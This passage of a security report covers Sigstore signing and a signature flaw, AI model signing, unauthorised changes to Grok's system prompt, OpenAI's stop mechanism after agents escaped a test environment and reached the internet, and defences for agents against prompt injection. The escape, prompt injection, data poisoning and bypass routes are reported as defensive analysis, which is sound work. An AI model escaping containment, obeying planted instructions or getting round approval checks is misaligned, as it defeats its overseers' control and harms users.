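The root keys sign the root metadata, a file that gives Bob's program the public keys of all the other services. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes how the project chose five holders from different companies and regions, who were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the holders can revoke it and record the time of the theft, so that earlier signatures remain valid. Nobody could repair the system this way if an attacker controlled three of the root keys.

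If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, as in the calculation for the DNS root, an attacker has about a 0.12% chance of getting three of the five, compared with 0.38% for three of the seven DNS officers. But the smaller group is more likely to have too few holders available to sign. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, that risk is also 0.12%, compared with 0.0006% for the DNS officers. The trade-off seems fair, since the holders keep their own tokens and don't all have to travel to a safe room.

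Rekor's first version supplied the time from its own clock, and its operator could have changed a recorded time without detection. The second version gets the time from a separate timestamp authority, so taking over the log is no longer enough to backdate a signature. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, one of the company's tools will not sign for the new log if no timestamp authority is available.

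The identity providers are probably the weakest part of the design, because Sigstore has to accept whatever they assert. In practice, projects also have few providers to choose from. Nesbitt reports that npm, the main library of JavaScript software, supports signed build records only for software built on GitHub or GitLab. For many projects, GitHub stores the source code, runs the build and vouches for the workflow's identity, so a single compromise of GitHub could corrupt all three.

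### Signing an AI model

An AI model is a set of large files, mostly numbers. The team that trains it is usually not the team that runs it, so someone could alter the files in between. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a common format for model signatures. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

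The signing program hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes with the file names in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The signature covers the manifest, so verification fails if any file has changed. The format works with models of any type and size. Developers can sign through Sigstore, or with a conventional key or certificate if they would rather not depend on a public service.

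NVIDIA's NGC catalogue adopted model signing in July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing tool, lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, as another adopter.

The person who checks a model has to know who should have signed it, because anyone can get a genuine certificate in their own name. To verify a model with version 1.0 of the signing tool, the user runs a separate command and supplies the expected identity and identity provider (Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the commands). In 2023 researchers demonstrated the danger of impersonation with PoisonGPT, an open model they had altered to state a false fact and uploaded under a name almost identical to the original developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose such a model or at least lead back to whoever had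 tampered with it. They would do so only for users who checked for the original developer's identity rather than a name copied from the false page.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular identity signed them, but not that the model is safe. If someone plants a hidden behaviour during training, for example by poisoning the training data, the developer may not know about it and will hash and sign the model as usual. Every later signature check will then pass.

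OpenSSF plans to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. These would help an investigator, but they would still be the signer's own statements. Detecting planted behaviour requires testing the model itself.

Signed files are also of little use to customers who use a model over the internet, because they send requests to the provider's servers and get back only text. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular version of a model, so customers have to trust the provider about which model produced the text.

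### Few programs check signatures by default

Software signing has spread faster than signature checking. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install software libraries. The test simulated a compromised repository that inserted malicious code into genuine packages, and ran each program with its ordinary settings. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default. Six others could do so after extra configuration. Nine had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine had no signatures to check.

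Python's standard installer, pip, was among those with missing or incomplete verification, although PyPI has supported Sigstore-based records since November 2024. Some installers also compare each download with a previously saved hash, but this doesn't help with a package they have never seen. For most users, a Sigstore signature currently provides evidence for a later investigation but doesn't stop a compromised package from being installed.

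### The key that fits every message

Programs that do check can still accept what they should reject. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that the company found by using an AI system for testing software. The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method based on an elliptic curve.

An Ed25519 public key is a point A on the curve. A signature is a 64-byte encoding of a point R and a number S. To check it, a program computes a hash h from R, A and the message, and accepts the signature if the first line below is true. B is a fixed point, like G in the calculation of eMudhra's keys.

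S × B = R + h × A

S × B = R + h × 0 = R, if A is the identity point

The identity point is the curve's equivalent of zero. Multiplying it by any number gives the identity point again, and adding it to another point leaves that point unchanged. The message affects the first line only through h, and the second line doesn't contain h, so a signature that satisfies the second line will satisfy it for every message. eMudhra's keys were weak because the private numbers were tiny, and here the private number is in effect 0.

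Sigstore accepted the identity point as a public key. In most systems this would do little harm, because a key's owner can already sign whatever they like, and someone who deliberately publishes a worthless key mainly endangers themselves. But Sigstore depends on the owner losing the ability to sign after ten minutes.

The timestamp should have enforced that limit. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature rather than the file, which is normally sufficient because each signature fits only one file. But when the key is the identity point, the same 64-byte signature can be valid for every file. A timestamp obtained during the ten minutes therefore also worked for files created years later. Because the timestamp was genuine, the checking program accepted a new file as having been signed while the certificate was valid.

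An attacker who stole one identity token could have used the flaw to keep signing as the victim indefinitely, even after the victim had changed every password. Without the flaw, the attacker could have signed only until the token and the last certificate expired. A developer with access to a project's release workflow could presumably have used the flaw before leaving the project to keep signing afterwards.

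Chainguard stresses that neither the treatment of the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, so tools that examine one program at a time missed the problem. Rekor's older timestamps would probably have prevented this attack, because Rekor timestamped each log entry, and an entry includes the file's hash. Moving to separate timestamp authorities dealt with the weakness in Rekor's clock but removed that link to the file.

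Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The public advisory followed on 3 December, which gave users 11 days to update before the details came out. As with the eMudhra keys, programs without the fixes remain exposed.

Anyone can look for past abuse, because Fulcio's log contains every certificate it issued and a certificate with the identity point as its key is easy to recognise. A similar search followed a 2022 flaw in which some versions of Java accepted a blank signature as valid for any message. Chainguard's *Is Sigstore susceptible to psychic signatures?* reported that Rekor rejected these signatures and that a search of its records found none.

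Sigstore originally avoided some of this risk by allowing only one signature method, built on the curve P-256. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes the later move to support several, including Ed25519. Each additional method adds more code and more unusual cases to get wrong. Adding alternatives was still sensible, because a system tied to P-256 would be in serious difficulty if the suspicions about that curve prove correct.

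### Expiry depends on the program that checks

A certificate file does not change when its ten minutes are over, and Fulcio's signature on it still verifies. The certificate counts as expired only because the relying party's program compares its dates with trusted evidence of the time. A program that skips this comparison treats the certificate as permanent.

Other Sigstore software had simpler errors of this kind in 2026. Version 2.0.0 of the Java library no longer checked the time in Rekor against the certificate's dates, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-48791*. To exploit this, an attacker would also have needed the temporary private key, which a signer is supposed to discard. The Go library ignored the expiry dates users set for their own long-lived keys, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026). Another error in the Go library, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-49834*, let one compromised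 log satisfy a rule that required several logs.

Sigstore has a shared set of tests for its libraries, but the test for the check missing from the Java library was faulty. Several libraries can pass the same faulty test and all have the same gap, so the test is a possible source of common-cause failure. Good tests would include expired certificates, late timestamps and keys that no honest signer would choose, and would confirm that every library rejects them. A timestamp that covered the file's hash as well as the signature would add a protection that doesn't depend on recognising bad keys. The attacker would then need a new timestamp for each new file, and its date would fall outside the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.

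## Insiders at AI companies: xAI's altered instructions and the rule of two

Twice in early 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Users noticed the results both times. An insider already has a login, unlike the attackers at LiteLLM, DigiNotar and Bybit, who had to break in. The usual defence against insiders is a rule of two, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action.

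### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot, which processes them before a user's message. The same prompt affects the answers every user gets, and most users never see it. Anyone who can edit it therefore has authority over many conversations.

In February 2025 Grok briefly followed an instruction to disregard sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump in connection with misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee for adding the instruction, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*. xAI reversed the change after users began to report it.

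The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok replies to posts on the social network X when a user tags it. That day it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in dozens of replies, even under posts on unrelated subjects (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the claims as false and reports that users discovered the fault, which lasted several hours.

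xAI explained the next day that somebody had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for changes to the prompt, and that person had circumvented it. xAI did not name the person or explain how they had been able to do this. In the statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change.
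- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI kept the first promise, as Neowin reported. The other two concern its internal systems, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept them. Even the first is weaker than it looks, because an employee who bypasses the review could change the live prompt and leave the published copy alone. To rule that out, users would need evidence from the server itself about which prompt it was running.

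The May change was easy to notice because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. The February change made Grok leave something out, which is harder to spot. A change that affected only a few kinds of question might have lasted for months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had given much the same explanation in February. If xAI already required a review in February, that change should have led the company to test whether an employee could bypass the review.

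### Why insiders are hard to stop

Most defences are designed to detect outsiders. An employee planning an attack logs in from their usual laptop with a genuine password, and much of the preparation looks like ordinary work. Employees also know the gaps in these defences, such as an emergency procedure that skips review or an old server that nobody monitors. Some of them run the monitoring, so they can switch off an alarm or explain it away.

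Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, examine how attackers could secretly alter an AI model, and consider an attack by insiders moderately likely. These insiders could include recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with strong ideological motives and people with a grievance. The most likely method is to add poisoned examples to the model's training data. They cite an experiment in which just 250 documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can poison public web pages and hope that the company collects them, but an insider can read the company's filters and write examples that will pass. Insiders can also reach the private data used in the later stages of training, which companies probably check less carefully.

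Executives are a particular problem because they can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to restrain them. Junior researchers have less power, but they work directly with the data and models and receive less scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne add that fear of prosecution deters some insiders, although they know of no court that has tested how US computer-crime law applies to an employee who uses legitimate access to corrupt a model.

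An insider may be careless, coerced or malicious, and controls don't work equally well against all three. Hackers reached Bybit's money through a developer at Safe who was probably careless at worst. Warnings of punishment do little to prevent mistakes, but narrow permissions limit the damage they cause.

Someone under threat may do what a blackmailer asks even if they are certain to be caught. The rule of two helps because the blackmailer has to threaten two people. It also protects staff, who become less useful targets when none of them can act alone.

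A malicious employee has time to plan around the controls. They can learn which actions set off alarms, wait until a strict colleague is on holiday and ask a friend to approve the change. Logs they cannot alter are more useful against this person than against the other two, because someone who wants to keep their job and stay out of prison has reason to fear a record of what they did.

xAI's account of the May incident does not establish which kind of insider was responsible. A stolen employee account could have left much the same traces, as the LiteLLM case showed.

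### The controls that AI companies report

AI companies have published more about protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, than about protecting its instructions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that 11 companies' policies cover the security of weights. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its controls. This control makes it harder for one employee to steal a model, but it would not have prevented either change at xAI, because neither altered the weights.

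In an older post on its research infrastructure, OpenAI described giving researchers temporary "least-privilege" access, meaning only what a task requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold whether or not they are using them, and was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. Temporary permissions have much the same effect as Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, since an attacker who takes over an account at a random moment will usually gain no special access.

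Banerjee and Aarne want companies to apply the rule of two to changes as well as to copying. Their proposals include requiring a second approval before anyone puts a model into service, edits a training dataset or updates the filters that remove poisoned data. Someone independent would then check that the model in service is the one approved. Logs that cannot be erased would record who approved what and which tests they had seen. They also recommend stronger insider-threat programmes, without going into detail. At other employers, such programmes typically combine background checks, monitoring of unusual access and a confidential way for staff to report pressure or concerns.

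Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies divide knowledge of their data filters among several teams, so that no single insider can explain the whole system to an attacker. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies apply any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' safety policies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to check whether the company had kept them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should not be "checking their own homework". They propose giving outside auditors access to confidential records and staff so that they can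 examine a company's models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They say that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms. An outsider on site can ask to see the log of a particular approval, which someone reading a published policy cannot do.

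### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

The power to stop a model is also an authority. Someone has to be able to give the order, and the machines running the model have to accept it only from that person.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why it matters how quickly AI activity can be stopped. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment through a flaw in a trusted component, an incident covered by CPO Magazine and others. In August, the company announced that its safety, security and research teams would receive the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. They were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

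On 20 September an AI agent in training reached the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this alert was one of the most serious kind, they missed their own deadline by two hours.

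In November OpenAI described a central system that can stop any of its frontier research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
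2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the server that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The server finds that it has none and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because permissions pass through a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. A job's permission is in effect a very short-lived credential, and the servers are the relying parties.

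The 35 seconds start when somebody or something decides to stop the job. In September most of the delay came before that point or from an automatic stop that failed, so a faster switch alone would not have helped much. The direct link from the monitoring system to Control Room is probably the more important improvement, if it works. Staff can test the link by regularly using it to stop harmless jobs.

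### If someone misuses the stop, or it fails

An intruder or insider who controlled Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. The shutdown would be expensive, and an attacker could use the threat for extortion, but the company would notice immediately and could restart the jobs. A more careful attacker might stop only the safety tests.

The opposite misuse, keeping a harmful job running, is more dangerous. Someone could remove the job's termination mark or exempt it from the check, and the servers would keep accepting its requests without any visible fault. Control Room is designed to fail closed, which means that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it is working again. This protects against crude sabotage, but not obviously against an administrator who uses genuine permissions to mark a forbidden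 job as allowed, since the system would be working normally.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because every frontier research job stops whenever Control Room is down, and staff with deadlines will want a way around it. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage, and a company might similarly respond to a few disruptive interruptions by adding an emergency bypass, which an attacker would then look for.

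The rule of two should therefore apply in only one direction. One person should be able to stop a model, because an unnecessary stop wastes some time and money, while a late one may be impossible to undo. Restarting the job, exempting it or changing the rules should need two. Suppose five people can give the order and each has a 20% chance of being unreachable at night, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that nobody can is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If two must agree, the chance that fewer than two are reachable is

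0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.7%,

which is 21 times higher.

A stop also works only on machines that check for permission. A thief who copied a model's weights could run them on servers that don't check with Control Room. The system does not yet cover all of OpenAI's smaller research jobs, and the company's public models run on separate infrastructure with its own procedures for taking them offline. Stan reports a related doubt about laws requiring an AI "kill switch", because large models run in data centres around the world and the company may not control all of them.

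### Powers that no one publicly holds

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit. The researchers used public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a typical AI developer, then applied methods that aviation, nuclear and chemical companies use to find dangerous interactions. Several powers and duties had no named person or team, including the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model and the duty to keep the access rules up to date.

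The researchers found a similar gap in decisions about deploying models. A named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but the public documents name no role that can withdraw it. The researchers acknowledge that someone may well hold these powers internally. But if two managers each think the other is responsible, an outsider can't find out, and the company may discover it only during an emergency.

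OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about who decides on safeguards. A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends them, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and in October 2025 regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements on OpenAI's new business structure (Fortune, 2025). This arrangement puts a check on the executives, whom Banerjee and Aarne consider the hardest insiders to restrain, but a committee that reviews decisions is a poor substitute for someone who can stop a job at any hour.

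Publishing the holder's name could make that person a target for bribes or threats. ICANN publishes the names of the officers who help guard the DNS root key, but each can do very little alone. An AI company could publish the role, the number of people who share it and how often they practise, without naming anyone.

American politicians are also debating who should have the power to shut down AI systems, and Stan describes two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave that power with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. A government power to stop models would help if a company's executives refused to act. It would also create another authority, and companies would need a reliable way to tell its genuine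 orders from forged ones.

### The cost of a second approver

Two-person rules slow people down, which is the main reason companies relax them, as LiteLLM did shortly before its October compromise. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", and they call for research into versions that cause less friction.

A second objection is that approval becomes a habit. The Oxford and SaferAI study describes how this happens with AI agents that write code. The amount of code grows while the review requirements stay the same. Exceptions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent also explains each change itself, and reviewers tend to accept the explanation. This can put them in much the same position as Bybit's executives, who relied on a false screen when they gave their approval.

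Both objections hold for rules that cover everything. A made-up example shows how much the risk depends on the reviewer's attention and the number of people with access. Suppose each person who can change a model's instructions has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to make a harmful change. The table gives the yearly chance that at least one such change gets through.

| People with access | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 90% |
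|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 15% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

A reviewer who approves almost everything is barely better than no reviewer. Cutting access from 200 people to 20 does as much good as adding a very careful reviewer, and the other 180 lose nothing if they never needed the access. Companies should therefore reduce access first and require a second approval only for the few actions that could do the most harm. These include copying the weights, deploying a model, exempting a job from a stop and changing a public chatbot's system prompt. Second approval suits system prompt changes particularly well, because a colleague can read the changed lines in minutes and a bad change affects every user.

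In an emergency, such as Grok spreading false claims at night, one engineer should be able to restore the last approved prompt alone, because two people have already reviewed it. Writing a new prompt can wait until a second person is available.

Companies can also assign reviewers at random, so that an insider can't choose a friend, and test reviewers to keep them alert. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples in training data to test whether the filters catch them, and the same method would work on people. A security team could occasionally submit a harmful change to the prompt, blocked from going live, and record whether the reviewer rejects it. After a few dozen tests, the company would know whether its reviewers were closer to the 20% column or the 90% one.

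## Approval systems for AI agents: the designs of 2026 and their tests

An AI agent that pays bills or publishes code needs credentials. It also reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and any of these can contain an instruction such as "first sign the attached contract". Planting such an instruction is an attack called prompt injection. Language models sometimes follow planted instructions, and the resulting requests look just like genuine ones.

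Approval software for agents therefore has to check whether a request reflects what a person authorised. It must do so where the agent can't alter the rules or the result, because a planted instruction might also tell the agent to switch off its safeguards. SecureClaw, which has a separate policy engine, is one such system. Of four other designs from 2026, three have been tested against attacks, and the fourth, Agent Authenticator, is only a proposal.

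### A hardware keystore and the misled signer

Many agents keep their signing keys in ordinary files or memory, where any tool the agent uses can read them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites the case of OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents, which lost private keys in under five minutes to an instruction planted in an email. A hardware security module (HSM) prevents keys from being copied, but the agent must still be able to request signatures, so an attacker can try to get the agent to use the key for them.

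Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority misleads a program that has it into using it on their behalf. An intruder at DigiNotar had to take over a server before the HSM would sign false certificates, but a sentence in an email may be enough to mislead an agent.

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei security laboratory in Helsinki, put five layers of checks around the key. Suppose a developer has reviewed a change to some code and asks an agent to sign it and add it to the project:

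1. The operator has already registered the agent, with a list of what it may do.
2. The system opens a short session and locks the developer's exact words into it before the agent reads anything else.
3. When the agent requests a signature, fixed rules check that the action is on the list and within the session's quota. They also compare the hash of the file with one that the developer registered beforehand.
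4. A second language model judges whether the request matches the developer's words. It receives the file's name and size, but not its contents.
5. The HSM signs.

The system relies mainly on the hash comparison in step 3, which requires the developer to know the exact content in advance. If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the change doesn't exist yet, so the system asks a person to approve the finished request. It also does this whenever the agent has fetched a web page during the session.

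The main experiment used three models that tend to follow planted instructions. Each model faced 12 combinations of task and attack four times, for a total of 144 trials. Each attack was an attempt to get the wrong document signed or to extract the private key. With the checks off, 26 attacks succeeded (18.1%), and none did with the checks on. The result with the checks on is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%.

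For the attacks that sought a false signature, the keystore stayed in place throughout and only the checks changed. Without the checks, 18 of those 108 attacks succeeded, so keeping the key in hardware was clearly not enough. (The keystore in these trials was a software imitation of an HSM. The team also confirmed that the system works with a real security chip.)

The evidence on false refusals is limited. All 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted succeeded, but only ten of them ran with the checks on. If the checks wrongly refused 5% of requests, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing no refusals in ten trials.

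The language model in step 4 was easy to fool. It blocked every attempt to substitute a file called appendix_b.txt for contract.txt, but blocked none in 60 trials when attackers named the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt. Sambrook and Sovio report this as a central finding, and they keep the model only because it saves people from some unnecessary interruptions.

The cases that depend on a person are harder to judge. When nobody had registered a hash, two of the models signed the attacker's file in 56 of 60 trials without the checks and in none with them. But every block came from a request for human approval that expired unanswered. In the trials of legitimate work, the test program approved such requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that a dangerous request reaches a person. It doesn't show that the person would reject a file with a plausible name, and Bybit's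 three executives all approved a request that looked routine.

The fixed rules and a software signature take about 10 milliseconds, and the language model adds about a second. The physical chip takes roughly a third of a second per signature. When 20 agents shared it, 67 of 100 requests failed because the agents' sessions expired while they waited. The chip therefore suits signing contracts and software releases better than a stream of small payments.

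### aiAuthZ: no action without a signed human message

An agent in a shared chat may receive a message from a stranger that reads "the owner has approved this". Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that ignores such claims and relies on cryptographic evidence of who is asking. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. If Alice asks her agent to send a report to a client, the request goes through these steps:

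1. Alice's program signs her message with a secret key that only she and the gateway hold. The signature also covers the time and a number that works only once.
2. The gateway checks the signature, rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that it has seen before, and records Alice as the person behind the session.
3. The agent asks the gateway for permission to send the email and quotes the identifier of Alice's latest message.
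4. The gateway applies Alice's permissions, which can limit the tools, files, web addresses and recipients, and how often the agent may act.
5. It adds the decision to a hash chain and allows or refuses the email before anything leaves.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models, running each combination five times. The provider cut one model's test short, leaving 116 combinations. The models attempted the dangerous action at least once in 44 of these, and the gateway blocked it in all 44. Price was a poor guide to safety, since the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks.

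That result is less impressive than it sounds, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the policy barred the person in these tests from using the dangerous tools. A comparison on nine cases from a study of real agents is a better test of the signed messages. The full system blocked all nine, but a version without signed messages blocked only four. In the other five, an outsider posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so the reduced version could not block the outsider without also blocking the owner. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison measures the value of the signatures, not the performance of a rival product.

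Signed messages don't protect against an instruction that works through the user's own authority. If Alice asks her agent to pay a bill that contains a hidden order to pay somebody else, the session still belongs to Alice, so only the limits in step 4 can help. Kodathala tested this with the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, and gave the gateway a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made on the attacker's behalf.

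The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. No attack had fully succeeded against either model without the gateway, so on this test it did more harm than good. Asking Alice to confirm a new payee would probably work better than refusing the payment.

Kodathala measured a delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds in reaching a decision. Communicating with a separate machine would presumably take longer.

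The gateway controls only the requests that reach it. In trials with two agent programs that kept their built-in tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's best remedy is to keep every password and key on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't log in anywhere. This makes the gateway a more valuable target, as the LiteLLM attacks showed.

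### Agent Trust Infrastructure: requests between organisations

A gateway can recognise its own users, but a university that receives a request from another university's agent has no shared list to consult. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, each organisation runs its own CA. Two universities that want to work together exchange their CAs' public keys and nothing else. When an agent at the first asks the second for a student's record:

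1. The agent signs the request and attaches a certificate from its own university's CA.
2. The second university checks the signature and the certificate. The certificate must be current, nobody may have revoked it or its university, and the CA may vouch only for its own organisation.
3. The second university confirms that its own agent, which will answer, is running the approved model, tools and system prompt. A released version of the software can check the caller's configuration too.
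4. A fixed rule lets requests from outside read records but never change them.
5. The second university adds each permitted action to its signed log.

The researchers simulated eight universities and tried 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings and three repeats. The share of attempts that failed rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with all of them, but the effect depended heavily on the attack:

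| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Somebody submits an approval a second time | 15% | 75% |
| One university orders another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

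ATI does little to stop attacks that use hidden instructions, because the misled agent has a genuine certificate and an approved configuration. The last attack looks the same as honest work involving two offices, so the system flags it for review but lets it through.

Legitimate tasks succeeded in 91% of 90 trials without the checks and 92% of 90 trials with them. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop.

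The overall figure of 84% is less reliable because, for three of the attacks, the researchers ran only some of the tests and inferred the rest. On the other 11 attacks, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no check targeted changed by 10 to 25 points, which gives an idea of the noise. The attack trials involved only two of the universities, and all of the software ran in a single process, so no certificate had to cross a real network.

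### Agent Authenticator: approval on the owner's phone

Many people now log in with passkeys, which are keys stored in a phone or laptop. The browser restricts each passkey to its own website, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Agents can't use passkeys by themselves, because each login needs a human gesture such as a fingerprint.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes an equivalent for agents. The agent gets a different hardware-held key for each service, and a separate program, the authenticator, controls the keys. The owner first signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, an expiry date and any actions that need fresh approval. Suppose publishing software is one of these, and the agent wants to release a new version of a library:

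1. The agent asks to publish.
2. The program that runs the agent supplies the address of the software registry, which it reads from the live connection. The language model can't choose or change this address.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and sends a summary to the owner's phone.
4. The owner approves with their passkey. The approval covers a hash of this one action, so nobody can reuse it for another.
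5. The authenticator signs with the agent's key. The registry checks both signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with that key.

This design would have made the October attack on LiteLLM much harder if PyPI had enforced it. The intruder used two stolen tokens to satisfy a two-person rule, but under this design would also have needed an engineer to approve the release on a phone.

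Ganesan judges from incident reports that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and limited the damage in the other two. Nobody has built the full system, so there are no figures for attacks, false refusals or delay. The security argument is also informal. Ganesan notes that most desktop computers can't prove which program requested a signature from the hardware, so the authenticator has to identify the program in software, and an administrator can defeat that check.

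The phone also shows a summary written by the authenticator. If an attacker controlled the authenticator, the owner could be left like Bybit's approvers, with a trustworthy device and a false description. Even if the summaries are accurate, owners may stop reading them after dozens of requests, and Ganesan calls for user studies on this.

### What each design assumes is safe

| Design | What its authors assume or exclude | What an attacker could do if that failed |
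|---|---|---|
| Hardware keystore | Nobody has compromised the core of the operating system or physically attacked the HSM | Register the hash of a false document, which the HSM would then sign |
| aiAuthZ | The gateway's machine, its master key and the users' secret keys are safe | Approve anything, and forge messages from any user |
| ATI | Signing keys are secure, and machines report truthfully what their agents are running | Create false agents for one organisation and rewrite its log |
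| Agent Authenticator | Nobody has administrator access to the owner's computer, and the company's login system is sound | Obtain signatures for anything the mandate allows, perhaps with a misleading summary |

aiAuthZ is the most exposed, because the gateway that approves requests also holds the secret keys that prove a person made them. An intruder there could invent both the human message and the approval. Kodathala concedes that, for the same reason, the log can't convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. If each user signed with a private key that stayed on their own device, a compromised gateway could still approve a bad request but could not fake the user's part in it.

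ATI's admitted weakness is that whoever holds an organisation's logging key can write a false but valid history. This is more serious because the logging key is also the CA's key, so a thief could invent an agent, use it to read private records and then produce a log that omits all of this.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* suggests using independent witnesses, protecting keys in hardware, and regularly depositing the log's latest hash somewhere outside the organisation's control. Witnesses or deposits would limit someone who stole a key to rewriting the newest entries. They would also reveal deletions from the end of the log, which ATI can't currently detect. Hardware protection alone would not stop an intruder on the server, as DigiNotar found.

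A separate key for the log would help too, and Agent Authenticator has one. It also includes the log's latest hash in every signed request, so each service the agent uses becomes a witness without extra work.

### One authority or several

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents governed by one organisation and agents governed by several under agreed rules. In the second arrangement, which they call federated, no single organisation can correct the whole system. aiAuthZ is an example of the first arrangement and ATI of the second.

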